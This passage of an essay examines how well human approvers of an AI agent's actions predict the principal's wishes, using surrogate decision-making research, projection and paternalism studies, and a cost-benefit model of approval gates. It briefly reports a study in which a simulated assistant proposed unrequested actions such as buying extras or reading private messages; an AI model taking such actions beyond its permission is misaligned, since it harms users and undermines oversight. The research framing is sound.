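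A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that people's preferences can change within days. Participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT and said which they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had originally found one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had found it only slightly better.

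The repeat rate matches the 68% for surrogates only by coincidence, since the tasks have little in common. But it can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how accurately anyone could predict these choices. A simple version of the estimate assumes that every question has two possible answers and that people answer afresh each time.

If people lean one way on every question and follow that lean 80% of the time, their two answers to the same question will match 68% of the time, because both answers follow the lean 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and neither does 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A predictor who knew every lean would be right 80% of the time. If people instead always give the same answer to 36% of the questions and toss a coin on the other 64%, their answers will also match 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but the best predictor would be right only 68% of the time. With a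 repeat rate of 68%, the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80%.

Decisions about life support may well be more consistent than ten people's choices between chatbot responses, so we can't infer from those choices the highest accuracy a stand-in could reach in predicting life-support decisions. Other judgments also seem more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale and later rated the same pairs in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point.

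People are also inconsistent about what agents may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background whether an assistant should ever do things like buy a travel extra or read private messages without being asked. They then supervised a simulated assistant that proposed such actions. In one group, 56 of the proposals that reached a participant for a decision were of a kind that person had answered "never" to, and participants approved 24 of them. A brother who relied on their "never" answers would have predicted those 24 decisions wrongly. Of the 35 people in the group, 17 approved at least one such proposal, usually within minutes of saying "never", since sessions averaged about 11 minutes. They may have had good reasons, because a $12 insurance policy is easier to accept than an unnamed "optional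 add-on".

An approver's accuracy in predicting a principal's decisions should be compared with how often the principal would make the same decision again. If Ruth wavers between two options and the approver guesses the wrong one, the mistake probably does her little harm, because she nearly chose that option herself.

### Strangers as judges

Paid reviewers don't know the principal at all, so the medical studies of relatives are weak evidence of how accurate these reviewers are. Research on labelling text is a closer comparison, because companies and researchers often pay strangers to judge what a writer felt or meant.

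Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared strangers' emotion labels with the writers' own. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or none. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Even for the strangers' majority view, agreement with the writers (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Strangers who resembled the writer did slightly better, averaging 0.32 against 0.28 for the others on a 0-to-1 score that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions.

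Naming an emotion from a list of 27 is harder than answering yes or no, and an emotion isn't a preference. The result matters most for approvers who review messages. An approver reading a draft email to Ruth's old friend may not be able to tell whether it is angry or just how the two of them joke.

Strangers may do better on purchases and permissions, because they can often go by what most people want. In Yan's study, 34 people decided on all 18 of the assistant's proposals themselves. They approved about 94% of the 11 that were necessary for the day's tasks, but disagreed much more about the seven that went beyond the tasks. Most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 12 wanted the travel insurance, 11 a $25 lounge pass and 7 a public post about the trip.

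A stranger who gave the majority's answer to each of those seven proposals would have matched the individual's decision 71% of the time, and about 85% of the time across all 18 proposals. These figures slightly overstate the stranger's accuracy, since the majority comes from the same 34 people, and no real money was at stake. Still, they suggest that a reviewer could approve routine steps quite safely for someone they have never met. But a reviewer who followed the majority would refuse the lounge pass for everyone, including the third of participants who wanted it.

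Research on sharing personal data supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what an imagined assistant could share with various apps, and found that people's choices often resembled those of other participants. Software without access to a person's earlier choices predicted 66.9% of their answers, and the full system, which could learn from those choices, predicted 85.1%. *PrivacySIM* (2026) emphasizes how much answers varied in the same data. Participants rarely all gave the same answer to a request, and one person might share their location with one app but not another. A reviewer who knew only that Ruth is "private" therefore couldn't tell which apps she would let access her location.

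### From life support to plane tickets

No published study seems to have directly tested how well a third party who approves an AI agent's actions predicts what the principal would have decided. In the closest study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's actions, and scored their answers against a written policy of what the agent was allowed to do. That tests whether reviewers can apply the authority standard, which they could do perfectly without knowing what the principal would have wanted.

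For now, we can only estimate approvers' accuracy by extrapolating from medicine, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results. The main reason to expect better results is that ordinary purchases leave a record. Daniel can look up Ruth's last ten flights, but if she fell into a coma for the first time, her family would have no earlier treatment choice to look up. Ruth can also tell Daniel when he gets a flight wrong, while a surrogate's patient often can't. Shalowitz and colleagues also suspect that surrogates do worse in real life than on questionnaires because they are grieving or struggling with the medical facts, and approving a taxi doesn't involve that kind of strain.

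On the other hand, an agent's proposals often involve choices that are hard to predict. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which surrogates were more accurate in more extreme scenarios, where patients presumably agree with each other more. Few purchases are extreme, and whether Ruth would pay $40 for a taxi may depend on how heavy her bag is and whether it is raining. The review also found that surrogates predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. Adding a similar instruction to approval requests could be an easy improvement, because "Allow or deny?" alone doesn't specify whose preferences Daniel should use.

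The medical studies also count every mismatch equally, which makes sense when nearly every question is about life-saving treatment. Salerno and colleagues found that the software practitioners they studied cared whether an action matched what they wanted, and also whether they could undo it and work out afterwards what had happened. An approver who is right 70% of the time may be good enough for refundable tickets and calendar entries, but would be dangerous for bank transfers and for messages, which can't be taken back once someone has read them.

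Ruth and Daniel could themselves test how well he predicts her answers, by separately answering twenty of the agent's past proposals, as the patients and surrogates did. They should include several that Ruth is likely to refuse, because otherwise Daniel could score 95% by approving everything. If Ruth answers the same twenty again a week later, they can also tell how much of the disagreement comes from Daniel's mistakes and how much from changes in her own answers.

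## Why approvers drift toward their own preferences

If Daniel takes that test and gets six of the twenty proposals wrong, his mistakes may well follow a pattern. He never pays for comfort himself, so he may have refused most of the taxis and aisle seats that Ruth would have paid for. Psychologists call this projection, which means predicting another person's preferences by assuming they resemble one's own.

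Projection explains only some bad decisions, though. Daniel could correctly predict that Ruth would buy the direct flight, and he could still refuse to approve it. People often make choices for others that they don't expect those people to make for themselves, and better predictions won't help much then.

### Four ways to look at Ruth's flight

*Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision-Making* (Tunney and Ziegler, 2015) describes four perspectives someone can take when deciding for another person. Suppose Daniel is picking Ruth up from the airport, and the direct flight lands in the afternoon while the connecting one lands at midnight.

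| Perspective | What Daniel asks | His answer on the $600 flight | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | What would Ruth choose? | Approve | Substituted judgment |
| Benevolent | What should Ruth choose, for her own good? | Refuse | Best interests |
| Projected | What would I choose in her place? | Refuse | None |
| Egocentric | Which flight suits me? | Approve | None |

"Egocentric" here means serving Daniel's own interests, such as avoiding a midnight drive to the airport. When he asks what he would buy in Ruth's place, he means well but uses his own taste to answer a question about hers. The authority standard isn't in the table because Daniel can check a $500 limit without taking anyone's perspective.

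In Tunney and Ziegler's model, someone facing an important decision works out all four answers and then chooses by a kind of weighted vote. The weights depend on the person's goal, how well they can take someone else's perspective, how well they think they know the other person, how much is at stake, and whether they will have to justify the decision.

Some made-up weights show how this could go wrong. Daniel gives 0.5 to what Ruth would choose, 0.2 to what is good for her, 0.2 to what he would do in her place, and 0.1 to his own convenience. Ruth's likely choice and his convenience favor approval, and the other two favor refusal, so he leans toward approval by 0.6 to 0.4. Then he starts to doubt that he knows what Ruth wants, and moves 0.3 from what she would choose to what he would do. He now leans toward refusal by 0.7 to 0.3, although he has learned nothing new about Ruth or the flight.

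Tunney and Ziegler expect people to shift toward their own preferences when deciding for someone they don't know well, and to put less effort into trivial decisions than important ones. Both predictions suggest problems for approval gates, where the approver may be a stranger and most requests are small. But their model organises earlier findings, and they didn't test it in that paper.

### Predicting other people from oneself

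In an early study of projection in medicine, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) found that surrogates' predictions of patients' wishes about life-sustaining treatment were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients' actual wishes.

*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* measured the same thing with a broader set of preferences. Ninety pairs of relatives were recruited at a hospital in Riyadh, split equally between married couples, parents with a grown-up child, and siblings. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would.

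The researchers then compared the rankings using correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. People's predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with their own rankings but only 0.42 with their relative's real ranking. The second correlation fell to 0.26 after the researchers removed the accuracy that people could have achieved just by resembling their relative.

These averages imply that the relatives' own rankings had a correlation of roughly 0.35 with each other. People therefore predicted that their relatives were much more like them than the relatives really were. Knowing their relatives for decades helped them only a little. Their predictions scored 0.42, compared with about 0.35 if they had submitted their own rankings.

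### When projection is reasonable

Some projection is sensible, because one's own preference is evidence about what other people like. Suppose Daniel doesn't mind changing planes and has no idea how common that is, so he considers every possible share of the population, from nobody to everybody, equally likely (a uniform prior). Before he takes his own preference into account, he should put the chance that another person shares it at 1/2.

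His own taste then counts as one observation. If the true share is *p*, the chance that Daniel himself would turn out not to mind is also *p*, so a high share fits what he has observed better than a low one. Weighting each possible share by *p* and taking the average gives:

∫*p*² d*p* ÷ ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. So if Daniel knows nothing else, he is right to think it 2/3 likely that another person shares his preference.

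In general, if *k* out of *n* people have a preference, the chance that the next person has it is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Suppose Daniel asks ten other people and only two share his view. Counting himself, that is three out of eleven, so the estimate falls to 4/13, or about 31%. Without him, it would be 3/12, or 25%. His own preference now moves the estimate by only six percentage points, down from 17 when it was all he had. If he still thinks most people share his view after hearing these ten answers, he is projecting too much.

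A paid reviewer's own preferences should have only a tiny effect on their estimate of what someone else wants. In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, 11 of 34 people wanted the $25 lounge pass. By Laplace's rule of succession, a reviewer with no opinion about airport lounges should estimate a 33% chance that the next person wants the pass, and a reviewer who loves lounges should raise that to 35% by counting themselves as one more person who wants it.

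The calculation assumes that Daniel is a typical member of the group and knows nothing about Ruth. His taste should count for more if siblings are more alike than strangers, as they may be, and for less if all his friends call him a miser. But Daniel also knows how Ruth has chosen before. If she paid for the direct flight on all of her last ten trips, applying the rule to her own choices gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that she would do so again. Even if Daniel counted his own taste as an eleventh trip on which she took the connection, which would give it far too much weight, the probability would still be 85%.

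Approvers who know almost nothing about the principal can therefore reasonably start by projecting their own preferences, but this is hard to justify when they have the principal's booking history.

### Choosing something other than the prediction

Even if Daniel predicts Ruth's choice perfectly, he may not make it for her. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships, aged 18 to 80 and living in the UK, for both predictions and choices. Participants imagined an illness that would kill the patient without a burdensome treatment. If the treatment worked, the patient would return to their current health. If it failed, the patient would end up bedbound in one scenario and unaware in the other.

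The chance of success fell from 90% to 10% in steps of ten points, and participants said at each step whether to accept the treatment. They did this once for themselves, once for their partner, and once as they thought their partner would answer, in random order. The researchers worked out the chance of success at which each person switched from accepting to refusing.

People predicted that their partners would want about the same minimum odds as they would themselves, and the 1.9-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted odds 6.7 points lower than their own minimum and 4.8 points lower than the minimum they had predicted for their partner. On average, someone who wanted at least a 50% chance for themselves would have accepted about 43% for their partner.

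When people decided for their partners, their choices were strongly related to their predictions of what the partners wanted, but their own preferences had a separate influence. If two people made the same prediction, but one would have held out for odds ten points better when deciding for themselves, that person also tended to hold out for about three points more when deciding for the partner. People who had discussed the end of life with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, but their choices were no closer to their predictions. Nobody asked the partners what they wanted, so the experiment can't show how accurate the predictions were.

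Doctors show a similar gap between the treatments they would choose for themselves and those they recommend to patients. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave US primary care physicians one of two scenarios, each with one treatment that offered a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned each physician either to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment to one.

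| Scenario | Physicians | Chose the higher death rate for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 242 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Avian influenza | 698 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

The numbers don't show which answer was better, so they don't establish that the physicians were failing their patients. Physicians may give side effects too much weight when they imagine having them, or too little when someone else will have them. The gap can also be much smaller. In *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?*, surgeons recommended surgery for patients 44.2% of the time and chose it for themselves 38.5% of the time.

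Outside medicine, people aren't generally more cautious for others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, but the direction varied with the type of decision. People were more cautious for others in medical decisions and bolder in social ones, such as whether to ask someone out. With money, they took more risk for others when the choice was about gains and less when it was about losses. *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), another meta-analysis, describes some studies that found riskier choices for others, some that found safer ones and some that found no difference.

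One explanation, social values theory, is that people choose for others whatever their society approves of. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) notes that people in earlier studies made riskier decisions for others where taking risks is valued. The theory predicts more cautious decisions for others where caution is valued, as with physical safety. This fits the medical and social results quite well, though it is hard to say in advance what society approves of in a given case.

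If the theory is right, an approver may also drift toward the choice that looks respectable. Saving money after a hospital stay looks responsible, so even a brother who always flies direct might refuse the $600 fare for Ruth. To notice the problem, he would need to compare his decisions with what he predicts she would choose, since comparing them with his own habits wouldn't reveal it.

### Why people limit other people's options

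An approver who refuses a proposal takes an option away from someone, usually with good intentions. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne decide which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu offered nothing today and €15 in six months, €3 today and €10 later, or €5 today and €1 later. The deciders could remove options, or leave the menu alone and send advice. Their own pay didn't depend on what they removed.

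On average, deciders removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. About 38% never removed anything. When deciders removed something, they said in 65% of cases that the smaller menu was better for the other person.

The deciders seem to have disapproved of impatience itself. They might have been trying to protect people from temptation, as Daniel would be if he refused the extras that a countdown clock always rushes Ruth into buying, but they restricted the menu just as much when the researchers delayed all the payments by a week so that nobody could have cash immediately. In another version, the researchers assigned an exchange rate that determined which of two kinds of payment the other person preferred, so there was little to disapprove of. Deciders removed something and called it helpful in only 12% of those rounds,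 compared with 26% in the main version.

Ambuehl and colleagues also found that the most patient deciders restricted others the most. This fits the idea that people who are proud of being patient hold others to the same ideal. The study also tested whether people who always spend too soon try to save others from the same mistake, in which case the least patient deciders would have restricted others the most. Among deciders who ever removed options, the most patient allowed others about €1 less today than the least patient did, when the most anyone could take was between €4 and €6. Outside the laboratory tasks, participants who smoked were less likely to support higher tobacco taxes in Switzerland, where they didn't live.

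Daniel's refusals probably work the same way. He never buys direct flights, so when he refuses Ruth's, he is more likely to be treating his own thrift as the right way to live than sparing her a regret he has had himself. Treating thrift that way is harder for him to notice because it feels like good judgment.

Patient deciders also expected others to be patient, so they assumed hardly anyone would want the options they removed. Among those who restricted others, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. An approver who thinks nobody needs a taxi may refuse one without realising that the principal will mind.

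Telling people more about the person they are deciding for helps only partly. Deciders restricted an impatient person less if that person said they were happy being impatient, so they did care about the person's view. But neither this information nor the figures on what most people choose weakened the link between the deciders' own patience and the limits they set. In a related experiment, *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), deciders knew what the other person preferred. When they imposed an option, they relied on that preference and their own to a similar extent. They were also more likely to impose an option if it carried no risk, which is a separate tendency from favouring what they liked.

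These experiments used small sums and strangers, and a brother may well care more about getting it right. Still, the results suggest that a note on Daniel's screen saying "Ruth prefers direct flights" would not stop him from considering his own preferences.

### Whether instructions or accountability help

The obvious remedy is to tell approvers to decide as the principal would. Surrogates seem to predict another person's choices better when researchers specifically give them that instruction, but no trial seems to have tested whether it also changes the choices they make for that person.

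Many surrogates try to follow the other person's wishes without being told to. When Batteux and colleagues interviewed 12 older couples, they deliberately never mentioned substituted judgment, and the participants overwhelmingly said they had tried to decide as their partner would want. An instruction to respect their partner's wishes would have told them to do what they thought they were already doing. Yet they accepted treatment for their partner at odds about nine points worse than they would accept for themselves. They explained that they wanted to give their partner a better chance of living, and some fell back on what they would do themselves when they weren't sure of their partner's wishes.

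People's own preferences can also influence them while they are trying to follow someone else's. Chicago Booth's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* describes a 2022 study by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich, in which surrogates learned what other people liked but didn't always choose it for them. They often moved the mouse toward their own favourite before correcting themselves. Smith advises anyone deciding for someone else to begin by recognising their own preferences. Daniel could take a few seconds to admit to himself that he would take the connection, then ask what he knows about Ruth that suggests she wouldn't.

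Changing the question may work better. In Batteux and colleagues' partner experiment, the 153 participants answered differently when asked what their partner would choose than when they had to choose for the partner. An approval request could therefore include the question "Would Ruth approve this?" before the allow and deny buttons. If Daniel answers yes and then refuses, he will at least notice that he needs a reason, and he may have a good one, such as her $500 limit. But the question wouldn't correct a prediction that reflects his own preferences rather than Ruth's, and it would be a nuisance on every $3 purchase.

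Holding approvers accountable could also help. Tunney and Ziegler predict that people who expect to justify a decision will consider all perspectives and weigh them more appropriately. In their meta-analysis, Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment in which people took more risk for others than for themselves, but the difference disappeared when the researchers held them accountable. However, Batteux and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear legal consequences. They had too few studies of accountability to estimate its usual effect.

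These results may not conflict, because people's choices for others depend on which mistakes they expect to be blamed for. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* starts from the idea that people who choose for others worry about being blamed when things turn out badly. Ruth may never learn about a taxi Daniel refused, so he will usually be blamed only for what he allowed. His safest policy is then to refuse more, and he can do that while sincerely believing that he is being careful with her money.

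The agent could send Ruth a weekly message listing what Daniel approved and what he refused, with a note from him about anything he thinks she would have wanted. She could then ask him, for example, why she had to wait for the bus with a suitcase.

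## What people want from those who decide for them

When Daniel applies his own preferences to Ruth's trip, he makes a mistake only if she wants him to apply hers, and she may not. Some people care more about who decides for them than about whether the decision matches what they would have chosen. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking patients about leeway, the freedom a person gives a stand-in to depart from their stated wishes.

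### How much leeway patients give

In *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directive followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues interviewed 150 dialysis patients who could still make their own decisions. The patients said whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then said how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if doing so was in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% chose no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

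The two largest groups wanted opposite things, so a surrogate who assumed that patients want something in between would have been wrong about 70% of them. Even the patients who gave complete leeway gave it for decisions in their best interests, not for decisions based on the surrogate's own preferences.

Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, analysed data from two earlier projects involving inpatients at five US teaching hospitals. The projects asked patients whether, if they lost the ability to decide, they would want their own stated preferences about resuscitation followed or would want their family and physician to decide. Among seriously ill patients, 504 of 646 (78.0%) chose family and physician, as did 363 of 513 older patients (70.8%). Patients who already had a surrogate were more likely to choose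 this option, and so were those who didn't want resuscitation.

*Deferred decision making* (Kim and Kjervik, 2005) reports nearly the same figure, 277 of 362 seriously ill patients in pain (77%). But it uses data from one of the same two projects, so it adds little independent support.

Newer studies haven't asked exactly the same question. In *Older patients and intensive care*, Rosada, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026) interviewed 161 hospital patients in Berlin, average age 82. They found that 73.1% would rather leave decisions about life support to someone else, and that patients named doctors and relatives equally often. More than a third had never thought about life support before, so some of them were probably handing over a decision they had no view on, which is easier than letting someone overrule a view they hold.

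*Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning*, a small study of care home residents, found less enthusiasm for deviating from directives. Of 44 residents, 21 wanted family or friends to follow their directives exactly, ten were comfortable with deviations, especially if following the directive would cause the family undue burden or suffering, and nine were unsure. Culture may matter too. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review, found that over half of patients preferred a surrogate to decide, and that this preference was particularly noticeable in Asian populations.

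### Why people give it

The most detailed study concerns medical research rather than treatment. In *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) surveyed 503 people aged 50 and over who lived near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Participants read about four hypothetical dementia studies and said whether they would want to take part in each if they could no longer decide for themselves. For each study, they then said how much "freedom or leeway" they would give a close relative "to go against your preference". They could answer none, some or complete.

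| Imagined study | Would take part | Would give some or complete leeway |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic test that needs a spinal tap | 84% | 69% |
| A trial of a new drug | 92% | 71% |
| A trial of a vaccine | 55% | 61% |
| An early trial of gene-transfer surgery | 48% | 57% |

Most of those who gave leeway gave only "some", which the survey didn't define. Between 9% and 16% gave complete leeway.

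To test whether people give leeway only because they haven't thought about it, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to spend a day hearing from experts and discussing the issues with each other. These participants' willingness to give leeway held steady or rose. A month later, 71% of them would give leeway even for the gene-transfer trial.

People also gave relatives more leeway to keep them out of a trial than to enrol them. Among those who wanted to take part, 74–81% would let a relative keep them out, but among those who didn't, only 36–43% would let a relative enrol them. Ruth may likewise not mind much if Daniel blocks a purchase she would have made, but object if he approves one she had ruled out. The comparison has limits, because staying out of a risky trial is usually safe, while refusing the last seat home can leave Ruth stranded.

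The main reason participants gave for allowing leeway was that their relative might have better information by then. Those who refused it mostly saw the decision as theirs by right. One wrote that "the choices I make about my fate are mine".

Someone who wants a stand-in to use new information may still want substituted judgment. Ruth might let Daniel depart from her plans if her discharge moves to Sunday, but that doesn't mean she has told him to use his own views about comfort.

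### Choosing a relative because they know you

People who want a relative to decide for them may still care a great deal about getting the treatment they would have chosen. Wendler, Wesley and colleagues surveyed 1,169 patients at a specialist hospital for *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*. Of the 229 who had already named a surrogate, 78.2% wanted that person to make treatment decisions if they became unable to, and the rest preferred their doctors. Of the 822 who hadn't named anyone, 66.1% wanted their family to decide. The most common reason for choosing a surrogate or relative was that loved ones knew which treatments the patient would want.

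That belief is often too optimistic, because surrogates are right about 68% of the time. Some patients would presumably choose differently if they knew this, but others would still want their daughter to decide, because they trust her to ask the doctors good questions or want her to be there.

The same survey asked patients about software that predicts a patient's choice from what similar patients want. If a car accident left them unable to decide, 78.9% would want the software used for them, provided it made surrogates' predictions more accurate, and 15.2% would not. About 54% wanted their family to receive the prediction, another 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. Most seem to have wanted both a more accurate prediction of their choice and a relative who could overrule the software.

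People may not have to give up much accuracy to have the person they want decide for them. *Surrogate Decision Making: Do We Have to Trade Off Accuracy and Procedural Satisfaction?* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014) compared several ways of deciding for a patient, such as a surrogate the patient chose, one the law assigned, and a joint decision by the family. People liked some of these procedures much better than others, but the procedures differed little in accuracy. If that holds for approvers, Ruth might as well have the one she prefers. That choice would be harder to justify if another approver, or software, predicted her preferences much better than Daniel does.

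### What stand-ins want, and what the job costs them

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people, recruited through four US hospitals, who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult in the past three years. Twenty-one would support using a patient preference predictor if it made surrogates more accurate.

The paper's abstract states that the other five rejected substituted judgment and decided by the patient's best interests. Its results section gives that reason for only two of them. Another doubted that a predictor could get accurate information if nobody close to the patient was there to provide it, and one feared that the predictor would discriminate. So the interviews show that some experienced surrogates reject substituted judgment, but they are weak evidence of how many do.

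The interviewees agreed much more about who should have authority. Of the 26, 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use a predictor, whatever the patient would have preferred. They argued that surrogates are responsible for these decisions and so should have the authority to choose how to make them. Howard and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which most patients cared more about accurate predictions than about sparing their families stress.

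The older couples Batteux and colleagues interviewed sounded more deferential. One described the surrogate as "sort of their representative in the thinking world". The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, since someone can aim to do what their husband would want and still insist on deciding for themselves what that is.

The argument from responsibility is fairly strong when a patient is dying, because the surrogate has to live with the decision. Wendler and Rid (2011) reviewed 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates in *The effect on surrogates of making treatment decisions for others*. At least a third of surrogates in the quantitative studies suffered emotionally from making the decisions, often for months and sometimes for years. They most often reported stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. Knowing what the patient wanted frequently made the experience easier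 for them. Howard and colleagues cite a study of intensive care patients' relatives in which a third developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

Approving a taxi won't cause anyone this kind of suffering, so Daniel can't cite it to claim much authority over Ruth's travel. He is more likely to be burdened by handling forty requests a week, some of them during dinner. A few decisions could be harder on him, such as whether to let her agent sell investments to pay for her care, and he would probably find those easier if she had told him what she wanted.

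Ruth may also care about the burden on Daniel. She might gladly pay for the direct flight to spare him a midnight drive to the airport. If so, his convenience is one of her own reasons, and he can count it without being selfish. But he should be careful about assuming this, because wanting to avoid the late pickup makes it easy to believe this about his sister.

### Where people want authority over an agent to stay

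Ruth, unlike most of these imagined patients, will usually be able to decide for herself when her agent asks for approval. People do sometimes hand over decisions they could make themselves. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a survey of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, 69% of whom preferred to leave medical decisions to their doctor. But doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, and Daniel doesn't know more than Ruth about which flights she can bear.

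In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant considered one from each area. The average answer was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Even for travel, only 21.1% of answers were that the AI should do the entire task.

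Many participants who wanted at least some automation said the AI should do much of the work while they kept control of important steps, which Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy". One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly said that a human should keep the power to review, approve, choose or override. The share of people who want an approval gate is probably higher, because the question didn't mention approval and people may have taken it for granted. Still, the figure is weak evidence for any particular arrangement.

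The questionnaire had no questions about approvers other than the user. Participants did rate how much they would trust different parties to complete each task, and the average was 3.41 out of 5 for a human worker, 3.43 for a human-AI team and 3.02 for an AI agent alone. But trusting a travel agent to book a flight is different from letting a brother veto the booking. The person who wrote "my approval" may have meant only their own, and might be no happier with Daniel's approval than with no approval at all.

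### If Ruth would want Daniel to use his own judgment

The medical findings suggest that substituted judgment can require a decision-maker to use their own judgment. If Ruth would want Daniel to use his own judgment, he follows her wishes by doing so, even where he would choose differently from her.

The argument works if Ruth has told him so. Suppose before her operation she lifts her $500 limit and says, "You sort out the flights. Do whatever you think is sensible." Daniel knows she would book the direct flight herself, but he thinks the connection is more sensible. She has one wish about the flight and another about who chooses it, and she has told him which matters more. Most patients in Puchalski and colleagues' study made a similar choice when they put their family's and physician's judgment ahead of their own stated preferences.

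It is much less convincing if Daniel only predicts that she would say this. He can't infer it from the surveys, because large minorities of patients want their surrogates to have no leeway at all. He is also likely to err in his own favour. Most of the surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed thought the surrogate should be in charge of the process, and Daniel may just as naturally assume that Ruth trusts his judgment. If she has never said or done anything to suggest that she does, he should assume that she wants her own preferences applied.

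How he should use any leeway Ruth has given him still depends on why she gave it. Here is what he might do about the $600 flight, again supposing she has lifted her limit.

| Why Ruth left the flight to Daniel | What he should do |
|---|---|
| She thinks he knows what she likes | Approve it, because she likes direct flights |
| He may learn something she doesn't know yet | Approve it unless something relevant has changed |
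| She wants to save him trouble | Pick whichever flight is easier for him |
| She thinks he is better with money than she is | Refuse it if he thinks it is a waste |

Only the last reason lets Daniel replace Ruth's view of what a comfortable flight is worth with his own. The first, which is closest to the reason patients most often gave Wendler and colleagues, calls for substituted judgment, because Ruth has left the decision to Daniel in order to get what she would have chosen. If he knows that he often guesses her preferences wrong, he should tell her, because she may have picked him in the mistaken belief that he knows them.

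The argument also has no force for someone who rejects substituted judgment. If Daniel believes that he should do what is good for Ruth, her wish that he use his judgment is one more wish to weigh. And the argument doesn't apply to a paid reviewer she never chose, because she hasn't given that reviewer any leeway.

Leeway over flights doesn't free Daniel from his other duties, either. He still can't pick a fare for the air miles without telling her, or approve a lie to her landlord. She can also take the leeway back whenever she likes.

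Howard and colleagues recommend that patients and surrogates discuss how the surrogate will decide, as well as which treatments the patient wants. The patient can say whether the surrogate should go by the patient's likely choice, the patient's best interests or the surrogate's own preferences, and the surrogate can say whether they are willing. If they can't agree, the patient should consider naming someone else. Ruth and Daniel could have this conversation before her operation, and if he says he could never approve $250 for comfort, she can ask a friend to handle the flights.

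## When an imperfect approver is better than none

Ruth's friend will sometimes guess wrong too, as will anyone else she could ask. Ruth could instead remove the approval gate and let the agent book whatever it proposes. Whether that would be better for her depends largely on how much harm the bad proposals do, because a mediocre approver stops some of them but also blocks some good ones.

### What a gate prevents and what it costs

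Suppose Ruth wants a share *q* of the actions the agent proposes. The approver allows a share *s* of the ones she wants and stops a share *t* of the ones she doesn't. Ruth gains *b* from each wanted action that happens and loses *L* from each unwanted one, and an action that never happens counts as zero. Each request also carries a loss of *c* from the delay and the approver's time.

Without a gate, every proposal goes ahead, and the average proposal is worth:

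*qb* − (1 − *q*)*L*

With a gate, it is worth:

*qsb* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)*L* − *c*

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the gate helps only if:

(1 − *q*)*tL* > *q*(1 − *s*)*b* + *c*

The left side is the harm the approver prevents. The right side is the benefit Ruth loses when the approver wrongly refuses an action, plus the burden of the request.

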